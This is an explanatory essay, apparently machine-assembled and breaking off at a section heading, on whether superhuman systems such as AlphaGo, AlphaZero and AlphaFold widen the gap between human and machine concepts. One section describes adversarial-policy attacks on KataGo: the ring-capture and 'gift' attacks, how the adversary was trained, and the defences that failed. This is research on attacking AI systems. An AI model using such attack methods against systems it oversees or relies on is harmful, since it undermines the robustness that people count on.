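# Whether superhuman AI systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold widen the communication gap with humans

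## What does it mean that superhuman AI widens the communication gap?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform a single task better than any person. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods. None of these systems gives reasons for its output. AlphaGo outputs a move and AlphaFold outputs the positions of atoms, so a Go player or biologist who wants to know why has to infer the reasons.

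Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, disagree about whether these systems will become easier or harder to understand as they improve. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect it to get harder, with superhuman machines probably widening the communication gap, the difficulty that humans and machines have in conveying to each other concepts that only one side has. "Superhuman" means better than the best humans on a stated task by a stated measure, but not necessarily on other tasks.

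### The claim and the view it answers

Hewitt and two colleagues, all of whom worked at Google DeepMind, published their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It mainly proposes that people coin new words for machine concepts. The claim about superhuman systems takes up a few lines in a reply to an objection they call automatic convergence.

Automatic convergence is the view that humans and machines understand the world differently at present, but that the differences will narrow and finally disappear as developers train larger models on larger datasets, without anyone having to work at closing the gap. Its holders point to language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Within a few years, these models went from barely managing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry, code and email drafts, and on this view each advance gave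 humans and machines more in common. Hewitt and colleagues connect the view with the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which exploit more computing power keep overtaking methods that depend on built-in human knowledge.

Hewitt and colleagues name nobody who holds exactly this view, but two other works make related claims. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online essay, proposes that learning systems converge because they are all under pressure to compress what they take in, and those that share an environment have the same regularities to compress, such as objects that persist over time. The essay adds that an agent relying on vision will learn different abstractions from one relying on sonar or smell. *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) surveys evidence that different neural networks represent data in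 increasingly similar ways. As vision models and language models grow, for instance, they become more alike in which pieces of data they represent as close together. The hypothesis is that networks are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. This convergence is between machines, so it supports automatic convergence with humans only if human concepts lie near the same end point.

In their reply, Hewitt and colleagues accept that the gap could have looked as if it were narrowing while machines were catching up with people. But they expect adversarial examples to persist. These are inputs with a change that means nothing to a person but alters the machine's output. For example, one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's response, and nobody can yet reason about why. They also argue that future systems are on track for superhuman performance, citing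 AlphaFold and AlphaGo, and that such systems will likely widen the gap because "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't". They conclude that convergence is therefore unlikely and that humans will have to expand what they know.

Both sides extrapolate. The bitter lesson concerns performance, and a model can get better at a task without doing it in a more human way. Hewitt and colleagues do not measure the gap at two levels of capability. Their examples are also specialised systems, whereas the trend they dispute is in language models, which learn from human writing.

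A few months later, two of the three put the worry more conditionally. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) warn that human understanding may fall behind "without major breakthroughs in interpretability". They propose that language models should teach people what the models have learned, while that knowledge is still mostly not superhuman. This treats the widening gap as a risk that people can do something about, which is a weaker claim than saying the gap widens by definition.

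### The H and M diagram

The argument relies on a picture of two overlapping circles, where H is the set of concepts humans have and M is the set a machine has. The picture goes back to Been Kim's invited talk at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. The talk's abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, gives the ultimate goal as a language that lets people learn from AI. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task. It should also be minimal, containing nothing superfluous, and transferable, meaning someone can teach it to another machine or a person.

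The overlap between the circles (H∩M) contains concepts that both humans and machines have, such as stripes. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes how Kim looks for these concepts. Researchers collect pictures of striped things, find the direction in an image-recognition network's internal numbers that corresponds to stripes, and test whether the network's "zebra" classification is sensitive to that direction.

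H−M contains what people have and the machine lacks. Kim's 2023 talk illustrates it with the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that is more than liking and less than love, never romantic, and slow to grow. Explaining it to a foreigner requires explaining a good deal of Korean culture, and Kim argues that machines start from further away than any foreigner because they do not have families or want to survive. A simpler example is a parent who lets a child take back a blunder in chess so that the child keeps enjoying the game. A chess program trained only to win has no concept of doing this.

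M−H is the region that matters for the claim. For example, a music service's software might group songs by a pattern in what people play next, and the groups might predict well without matching any genre or mood that listeners have a name for. Kim's own example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which professional players found very strange. The meaningless word that upsets a chatbot fits less well. It doesn't help with any task, so it is not obviously a concept by Kim's definition, and the two halves of the reply to automatic convergence may be about different things.

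The borders between human and machine concepts are also less sharp than the drawing shows. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts in the overlap would differ on careful inspection. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from the human one in systematic ways.

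The diagram shows that machines can come to share more concepts with humans while also gaining more that humans lack, a possibility the word "gap" obscures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans have 100 concepts in some field and a machine has 50, of which 40 are shared. A later machine has 300, of which 80 are shared. The overlap has doubled, and the number of human concepts the machine lacks has fallen from 60 to 20, as automatic convergence predicts. But the number of concepts unique to the machine has risen from 10 to 220. Both camps could cite this machine as support. Growth in the overlap, which is the evidence for automatic convergence, therefore doesn't by itself count against the widening claim. There is also no agreed way to count concepts.

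The prediction that the distance between the circles grows with capability comes from the 2025 paper. AIhub's account of the 2022 talk includes nothing about how the circles move over time, and the aim it describes is to make them overlap as much as possible. By 2023 Kim had ruled out M ever equaling H, because even two Koreans in a room do not agree on things. She advised people to choose which part of M to learn, because all of it is too much.

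### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero work

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates that a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250^150 possible sequences. No computer can try them all, so AlphaGo reduces the number it tries by using neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts.

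AlphaGo's policy network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what a strong human would play. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against older versions of itself, adjusting its weights after each result to favour winning, until it beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

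The value network takes a board position and outputs one number, an estimate of who will win. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but positions from the same game are nearly identical and share a result, so the network memorised the outcomes and did badly on new games. DeepMind solved this by training it on 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

Tree search puts these parts together by looking ahead. AlphaGo runs many simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it picks the move *a* in position *s* that maximises

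Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average score of earlier simulations that went through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N counts how often the search has already tried the move. Early on, the search follows moves that a strong human might play. As N grows the bonus u shrinks, and the search turns to moves it has neglected unless Q gives it a reason to stay. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it as

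V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, with a cruder and much faster policy choosing the moves. Equal weights (λ = 0.5) worked best. The score then updates Q for every move along the path, and once time runs out AlphaGo plays the move that it has visited most often.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the stronger one that had trained against itself. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. The first AlphaGo therefore had a fair amount of human knowledge built in. Anyone who asks why it chose a move can get probabilities, averages, visit counts and the line of play it explored most, but they have to work out a reason from those themselves.

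DeepMind then trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started from random play and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019). AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and began with no knowledge beyond the rules, according to Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*. A single network proposes moves and evaluates positions, tree search improves on its proposals, and the program repeatedly plays itself. Training pushes the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured, and its evaluations towards the actual results. AlphaZero therefore reached any concept it shares with chess players without seeing a human game. By the reasoning of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, this makes it a hard case for convergence, because AlphaZero and human players share little of their environment beyond the rules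 of the game.

"Superhuman" has a fairly clear meaning in these games because there are champions to beat. AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 before it met Lee Sedol. In chess, the comparison with humans was indirect. The best programs already outplayed every human, and by Kim's account AlphaZero beat the strongest of them, Stockfish, after only four hours of training. Elo ratings put humans and programs on one scale, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning about 79% of the time.

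Whether a program counts as superhuman also depends on how much search it does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) includes estimates of how strong a replica of AlphaZero is at Go. With 800 simulations per move, the estimates ranged from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman; one put the replica at 3,813 Elo, when the top human had 3,845. With 16,000 simulations and the same amount of training, its rating was about 1,040 points higher, enough to win about 399 of every 400 games against the 800-simulation version. A good part of the gap between champion-level play and play far above it can therefore come from more search, without any new concepts in the network.

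### How AlphaFold works, and what it beats

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and knowing the shape helps biologists work out what the protein does. Determining a shape in the laboratory takes months to years. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented the second version of the system, experimenters had determined the shapes of around 100,000 unique proteins out of billions of known sequences.

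AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and searches databases for evolutionarily related sequences from other organisms. It lines them up so that matching residues are in the same column. This alignment gives clues to the protein's structure because residues that touch each other in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, since a mutation in one favours a compensating mutation in the other. If laboratories have already determined the structure of a similar protein, AlphaFold 2 can use that as an input too.

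The network uses two tables of numbers. The sequence representation has a row for each relative and a column for each residue. The pairwise representation has an entry for every pair of residues and encodes how the two relate in space. Both pass through 48 blocks of the same design, which Jumper and colleagues named Evoformer. In every block, patterns across the relatives update the pairwise table, which in turn influences which parts of the alignment the network attends to. The pairwise entries also update one another in triangles, because the distances among three residues must be consistent. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so a table that breaks this rule cannot describe a physical structure.

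The final part, the structure module, turns the tables into a 3D shape. It treats each residue as a rigid body, starts them all at the same point with the same orientation, then moves and rotates them into position and sets the angles of their side chains. AlphaFold feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. It outputs 3D coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens, along with an estimate of how reliable they are for each residue.

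No person predicts protein structures by eye from a sequence, so there was no human champion like Lee Sedol for AlphaFold to beat. It was tested in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years, in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public. Over 87 protein domains (compact units within a protein), AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold's standing therefore depends on how closely its predictions match experimental results and how far it outperformed other software.

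Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts structure from sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. That is fair, but the human limit is different from the one in Go. Nobody can play Go at AlphaGo Zero's level by any method, whereas people can determine a protein's structure, slowly, with X-rays or electron microscopes, though not from the sequence alone. AlphaFold learned from the structures they had found. Jumper and colleagues report that even AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and that the system is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other chains.

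### Naming, learning and checking

People can fail to communicate with such systems in at least three ways, and the single word "gap" runs them together.

People may be unable to *name* a machine's concept. Chess players say "fork" and "pin", and conversations about tactics would be long-winded without these words. A new word would solve that problem, but Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Kim and colleagues imagine a program that teaches a chess concept under the label super_chess_37. The program would use the label from the first lesson, before the pupil had any idea what it meant.

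People may be unable to learn a machine concept because it lies too far from anything they know. Hewitt and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best what they can do with help but not yet alone. This is why the chess research they cite tried to teach its machine concepts to world champions rather than club players. Kim suspects that some of M is beyond human intelligence altogether.

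The gap may also mean that people can't check the machine's output. Kim and colleagues note that superhuman knowledge is hard for people to validate directly because they don't have it themselves. Yet AlphaGo and AlphaFold are both fairly easy to check without understanding the machine's concepts. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who won, though a win is evidence about the program's play as a whole and not about any single move. A laboratory can determine a protein's structure and compare it with AlphaFold's prediction. In medicine, a machine's recommendation might be in ordinary words and still be impossible for anyone to confirm, since, as Kim points out, good doctors disagree among themselves.

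Hewitt and colleagues say the gap widens because people don't know how to do the things they can't do. That reason bears most directly on learning. Their remedy is a new word, which bears first on naming. Their argument about AlphaFold and AlphaGo doesn't address checking, although a doctor or a regulator would probably ask about that first.

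## Does superhuman performance imply knowledge that humans cannot grasp?

The argument that Hewitt and colleagues give for a widening gap needs several steps, most of which they leave unstated:

1. The machine does a task better than any human can.
2. So it uses something that humans lack.
3. That something consists of concepts.
4. Those concepts are hard to translate into terms people understand.
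5. The more capable the machine, the more such concepts it has.

If all five hold, each improvement leaves people further behind. The first is true of any superhuman system by definition, but only in the sense that the system does better on average, against ordinary opponents or on ordinary inputs. The second is also true, but it is a weak claim because humans may lack only speed or memory. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but nobody needs new concepts to understand it.

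In their argument, "know how" can also mean either being able to do something or understanding how it is done. Nobody can play Go like AlphaGo, but people can understand how someone does a thing without being able to do it themselves, as a piano teacher may understand exactly what a concert pianist is doing. Communication depends on understanding, so superhuman performance doesn't by definition widen the gap. Whether the gap widens depends on the last three steps of the argument.

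### Three sources of superhuman skill

Superhuman skill can come from raw computing power, from a new way of reasoning with knowledge people already have, or from knowledge people do not have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) list these sources in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, for which they searched AlphaZero for chess concepts they could teach to grandmasters. They set computing power aside and call the other two "super-human knowledge".

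Programmers gave older chess engines human chess knowledge, and the engines' strength came from examining orders of magnitude more lines of play than a person could. Such an engine might reject a natural-looking move because one reply among thousands wins a rook eight moves later. A player would probably never find that reply during a game but can follow the line once shown it, and the line contains no new idea.

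AlphaZero's tendency to sacrifice pieces for a better position could be a case of new reasoning with old knowledge. Every serious player understands such sacrifices and sometimes makes them. A player would have to learn from AlphaZero when a sacrifice is justified, which is a new connection between familiar ideas. Hewitt and colleagues use a general statement about this tendency as an example of an explanation that is too broad to be much use.

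AlphaGo's Move 37 may be a case of new knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo "may have had a general concept" behind the move, one that nobody had thought of and nobody has yet understood. But the surprise alone is weak evidence of such a concept, because AlphaGo also looked ahead, and a deep enough search can find a strange move without one.

Inferring concepts from skill therefore requires separate evidence for each system. In AlphaZero, calculation and pattern recognition are also hard to separate as sources of skill. The network learns from the search, so some of what begins as calculation ends up closer to pattern recognition.

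### Perfect play from a table

In some chess endgames, computation alone is enough for perfect play. An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with a given small set of pieces, along with the best move in each. Programmers usually build one by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards one move at a time until every position has a result. To play, the program looks up the current position and makes the listed move.

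*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by the computer scientists van Emden and Vellino, describes two early chess endgame databases. M. R. B. Clarke reported one in 1977 for king and pawn against king, with 98,304 entries. Around the same time, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs built one for the harder endgame of king and queen against king and rook, with about 4 million entries.

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the side with the queen against Thompson's table. That side can force a win from all but a few starting positions, and masters can ordinarily do so against any human defender. Berliner and Day tried many times and failed. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not tell them, because the table contained only positions and moves.

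The table was superhuman at this small task, but what it had that Berliner and Day lacked was 4 million stored answers. Kim defines a concept as a minimal unit of knowledge that someone can pass on, and by that definition the table contained none. Yet it played the endgame perfectly, and no program can do better than that, so the number of machine concepts does not have to rise with capability.

People can still learn from a table by looking for features shared by all the positions with the same best move. Van Emden and Vellino describe using machine learning to do this. The result is a set of rules that takes up much less memory than the table and expresses regularities in the endgame that the table didn't.

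Chess has an estimated 10^50 legal positions, far too many to store in a table like Thompson's, so AlphaZero must use regularities to play well. Van Emden and Vellino argue that when memory and processing are limited, the best programs are likely to lie between a full table, which uses the most memory, and a full search, which uses the most processing. These intermediate programs group positions by their features or divide the game into subgoals. That is a reason to expect something like concepts in AlphaZero, but it doesn't establish whether people already have those groupings or could learn them one at a time.

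### Michie's human window

The British AI researcher Donald Michie took the Toronto games as a warning. He wrote that Thompson's program had no "conceptual interface", meaning that nothing in it corresponded to the goals, themes and ideas that chess masters use to ask and answer questions. In 1983 Michie and the chess master and computer scientist Danny Kopec named the problem in the title of a report, *Mismatch Between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*. A decade later, *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge* (Vlaanderen, 1994) still discussed the "mismatch problem" in knowledge engineering, the craft of building human expertise into programs.

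Michie asked whether a person can understand a program and whether a person can carry it out. Anyone could play from Thompson's table by hand if it were printed like a telephone directory, but the entries include no reasons for the moves. A program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line to the end is easy to understand and to check for correctness, but nobody can carry it out, because human short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves and replies.

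Other programs for the same endgame pass both tests. One might match each kind of position to a move. Another might match each kind to a subgoal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only far enough to reach it. Michie called the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out the *human window*. He thought AI researchers should find out whether a task has such a window and, if so, write programs that fall within it.

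All these programs can play the endgame equally well, but they differ completely in what a person can learn from them. The size of the gap therefore depends on how engineers build a system as well as on how capable it is. Hewitt and colleagues' argument omits this. It would still hold if, at the highest levels of skill, every workable program fell outside the window. For chess as a whole, van Emden and Vellino knew of no program that could both play strongly and explain its moves.

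People can also fail to understand what a machine is doing when it uses no concepts alien to them. In the 1970s, the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill, where a slab of hot steel passes through a series of rollers that must each run faster than the last. Engineers had accurate mathematical models of the process, but the computer did not perform well enough, so the company kept the human operators as supervisors who could override it. The operators couldn't understand how the mill behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was running more accurately than they could have run it. After they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they should have.

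Those models contained only human knowledge, but the operators had no way to use it while the line was running, so they could not check the computer's work. A steelworks or a hospital could run into this problem whether or not superhuman machines have concepts that people lack.

### Finding a solution and following one

Winning at Nim is a skill that is hard to discover but easy to learn. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. The trick is to write the heap sizes in binary and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the right move is to take two objects from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

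Somebody who plays Nim by intuition will lose nearly every game to a program that uses this rule. The player lacks the concept behind the program's moves and could lose for years without working it out, but could learn it in one short lesson. Being unable to match a program's play therefore does not imply being unable to understand it, and perfect play can rest on a simpler idea than mediocre play does.

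Hewitt and colleagues also concede, in discussing whether people need new words, that any machine concept may have a description in ordinary language, though possibly a long and cumbersome one.

A better defence of step 4 is that some solutions may have no short explanation. Suppose we write each strategy as a string of *n* bits. There are 2^n such strings but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one strategy in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits. Most conceivable strategies therefore have almost no pattern, and the only way to learn one of them is to memorise it.

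But strategies for real games, unlike random strings, can have short descriptions. The rules of chess and an instruction to search every line would fit on a few pages and regenerate all 4 million entries in Thompson's table. They are useless to a player at the board, who needs an explanation short enough to learn and quick enough to apply. Some tasks may have no such explanation, in which case Michie's window is empty.

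The Toronto games also suggest that a short explanation may cover most of a skill but miss the part that makes it superhuman. Berliner and Day presumably knew the usual principles for winning with a queen against a rook, which are good enough against human defenders but were not enough against perfect defence.

Nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's or AlphaFold's skill depends on knowledge that humans cannot grasp. Schut and colleagues conclude that the knowledge they found in AlphaZero is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", since four top grandmasters got better at finding its moves after studying examples. However, they had already discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another program. Their result shows that people can learn some machine knowledge, but gives little indication of how much they can't.

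### Are machine concepts incommensurable with human ones?

Fazi (2020) goes further in *Beyond Human*, arguing that there is nothing to translate because the abstractions of humans and of deep-learning systems are incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists by which to compare them. She takes the word from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who argued in 1962 that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, and she wants a more radical version for machines.

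Fazi starts from communication, arguing that two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and that humans and computers have none. One of her examples is a program that learns to recognise handwritten zeros. A person might notice that a zero looks like a vertical oval, but the program detects complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels, stored as tables of numbers. Fazi argues that no human would or could have come up with the features it uses. AlphaGo Zero is a stronger example, because even its training games came from its own play. She thinks "non-human" or "inhuman" describes it better than "superhuman".

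This leads Fazi to doubt much of the work on explainable AI. The US defence research agency DARPA, for example, has funded projects that aim to translate a system's workings into explanations for its users. Fazi suspects that there may be nothing to translate, because those workings could never be represented in human terms.

The weak point is the claim that humans and these systems have no common ground. AlphaZero and a chess player share a board, a set of rules and a goal, and both have to judge which side is better in the same positions. Researchers have also found correlates of human chess concepts, such as king safety, inside chess programs. These may differ from the human versions, as Hewitt and colleagues warn, but measuring the difference requires a common standard. Similarly, a person and a program can recognize handwritten zeros in different ways and still agree about nearly every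 digit, and anyone can collect the digits on which they disagree.

The mathematical origin of the term doesn't help her much either, because we can know a great deal about how two things relate even when they lack a common unit. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable, because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Yet mathematicians know that the diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long as the side, and they can narrow the range as far as they like.

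Fazi concedes some of this herself. She says that comparing human and machine thought is unavoidable, though always partial. She also reports Kuhn's point that people may be able to interpret a term, and so come to understand it, even when they can't translate it into their own language. Children learn a first language without translating from another. If machine concepts are untranslatable only in this sense, people might still learn them from examples.

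Even if she is right, her argument does not support the claim that superhuman systems widen the gap. It applies as much to a program that reads handwritten digits as to AlphaGo Zero, so the gap it describes depends on what kind of thing the machine is and would not widen with greater capability. She warns, more usefully, that an explanation may satisfy people even if it plays no part in how the machine works.

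### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go programs can outplay every human and still lack knowledge that ordinary players have, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by a team from MIT, UC Berkeley, McGill and the research group FAR AI, describes attacks on KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and trains in much the same way as AlphaZero.

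The team trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones that also searched more. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and while looking ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could feed positions into that network but had no access to the network's weights.

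The first adversary exploited a technicality, tricking KataGo into passing when KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but lost all 1,000 games after the team added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early. The team then trained another adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and this one found a weakness in how KataGo plays Go.

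In Go, adjoining stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

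The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals. But the adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it because they can see that the ring of stones is in danger.

People also learned the attack. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack on several other Go programs. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. A machine found the strategy, but a person could learn it from game records, without anyone having to find a concept inside the adversary's network.

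*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this weakness. The first came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started a small share of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Both worked well against the attacks KataGo had practised on, but newly trained adversaries defeated both.

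| Defence | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack by a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
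| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The new adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended KataGo. The defences still made KataGo harder to beat when it searched a lot.

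The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged a ring that stretches across much of the board. So Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It reached professional level, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

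Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily, which may be slightly too strong. The earlier team compared KataGo's internal numbers on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. A few of the numbers deep in the network changed sharply. The network therefore contains some information about the ring, and the failure may lie in how it uses that information to judge whether the group is safe.

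KataGo has no reusable concept of the ring. The rings in the later attacks differ in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players find these differences subtle and can defend against all of the variants about equally well, but KataGo's training on one variant carried over poorly to the next. A beginner can learn from one sentence that a ring is captured like any other group, which KataGo did not learn from a great many practice games.

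The ring attack is therefore better evidence against automatic convergence than anything in the five-step argument. KataGo passed human level long ago, and its developer trained it on the missing idea, but only people have grasped it so far. AlphaFold makes comparable errors on some physically altered inputs. But people can fully understand the ring, so this part of the gap does not come from their inability to follow a superior mind.

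It can still mislead people who rely on the machine. Many players review their games with KataGo and look first at its estimate of who is winning. In a ring position that estimate can stay above 99% until the group is nearly lost, and a player who trusts KataGo over their own reading has little reason to question the estimate.

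## How much of AlphaGo's play have Go players come to understand?

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs since 2017, so their games are a good test of how much people can learn from such programs. The best-known example Hewitt and colleagues give of something people haven't learned is a single move from 2016.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth, a move Go players call a shoulder hit. A shoulder hit presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, which gives the opponent territory along the side and the attacker influence over the centre. Players normally made this move on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. Playing it on the fifth line lets the opponent take a wider strip of territory, which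 professionals had learned to consider too much to give up for influence over the centre.

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that almost all the commentators agreed no human would play the move. Hassabis says they first thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose. He had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said.

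After examining the program, DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37. The figure presumably came from the policy network, which predicts human moves, so AlphaGo chose the move despite that network's low estimate. AlphaGo's search formula gives an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 the same bonus as a move with a probability of 0.5 that the search has already tried 4,999 times. The search would therefore have reached move 37 late, and stayed with it only if the positions that followed scored better than those after more human-looking moves. This suggests that AlphaGo's advantage over the commentators probably lay in how it evaluated those later positions.

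The low probability doesn't show that people couldn't have found the move. Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, move 78, and *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, SMARTmania's Czech retelling of the match, gives the same 1 in 10,000 estimate for that move.

Hassabis explains move 37 by saying that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo can't have foreseen that sequence, because a game can go in far too many directions over a hundred moves. More likely, a stone there was useful in many of the continuations it sampled. That explanation is plausible for one stone in one game, but players can't use it to decide when to try a fifth-line shoulder hit in the next game. A concept in Kim's sense would have to make that possible, so Hewitt and colleagues have reason to call the general concept behind the move "yet to be understood".

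They assume that there is a general concept, but Move 37 may have been best because of a dozen small features of that one position. In that case, players would have nothing to carry over to other games.

People did come to understand AlphaGo's "slack" moves, which it made when it was ahead and which seemed to give away points for nothing. AlphaGo made them because it maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 95% chance of winning by half a point over a 90% chance of winning by twenty. The game designer Frank Lantz discusses this with the American Go teacher Nate Morse in *go lives*, an interview from August 2026. Morse adds that KataGo, which also takes points into account, no longer plays slack moves. People could understand these moves using existing Go concepts once they knew what AlphaGo's designers had trained it to do.

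### What a program shows its user

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so professionals could only study the records of its games. The first strong public program, Leela, came out in February 2017. Anyone can now load a game into KataGo and see, for any position, the estimated chance of winning, the expected margin in points, the recommended move and the likely continuation. Korean professionals build their study around the "blue spot", the move with the highest win rate, according to the March 2026 newspaper report *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… 'AI 스승'에 대국 공부* in 세계일보. A long-standing study group of Korean professionals has declined because players now study with a program at home.

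A player learns little from the program's preferred move alone, because a small change elsewhere on the board can make it wrong and the player can't tell which stones it depends on. The continuation helps with this. Suppose KataGo recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, but in the continuation the opponent settles for a trade instead. The player can play the refutation and see how the program answers. If the refutation fails because of one white stone on the left, the player has found the condition that makes the recommended move work and can look for it in other games.

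Morse studies by forming a theory, for instance that a different order of moves would be worth half a point more, and testing it on KataGo. If KataGo's estimate falls by three points instead, he tries to work out why and adjusts the theory. Before these programs existed, he would have needed to ask much stronger players, and probably to travel to Asia to find enough of them. He warns that players who look at the program's answer first never form a question, and that weaker players have become far too confident about which move is "right".

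A continuation conveys only part of the machine's knowledge, because when it ends the player again has only a win rate, with no explanation. Morse thinks the machine's advantage lies in judging these final positions. In his opinion, top professionals read out sequences about as well as KataGo does. But a professional may read two completely different lines to the end, one of them winning by 8 points, and be unable to tell whether the other wins by 7 or 9. KataGo judges such positions far more accurately by combining hundreds of internal signals. Some of them track things a player would recognise, such as a *ladder* (a zigzag chase across the board), but most are obscure. If Morse is right, continuations teach people reading, the skill in which top professionals were already nearly level with the machine.

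### Better moves in the first sixty

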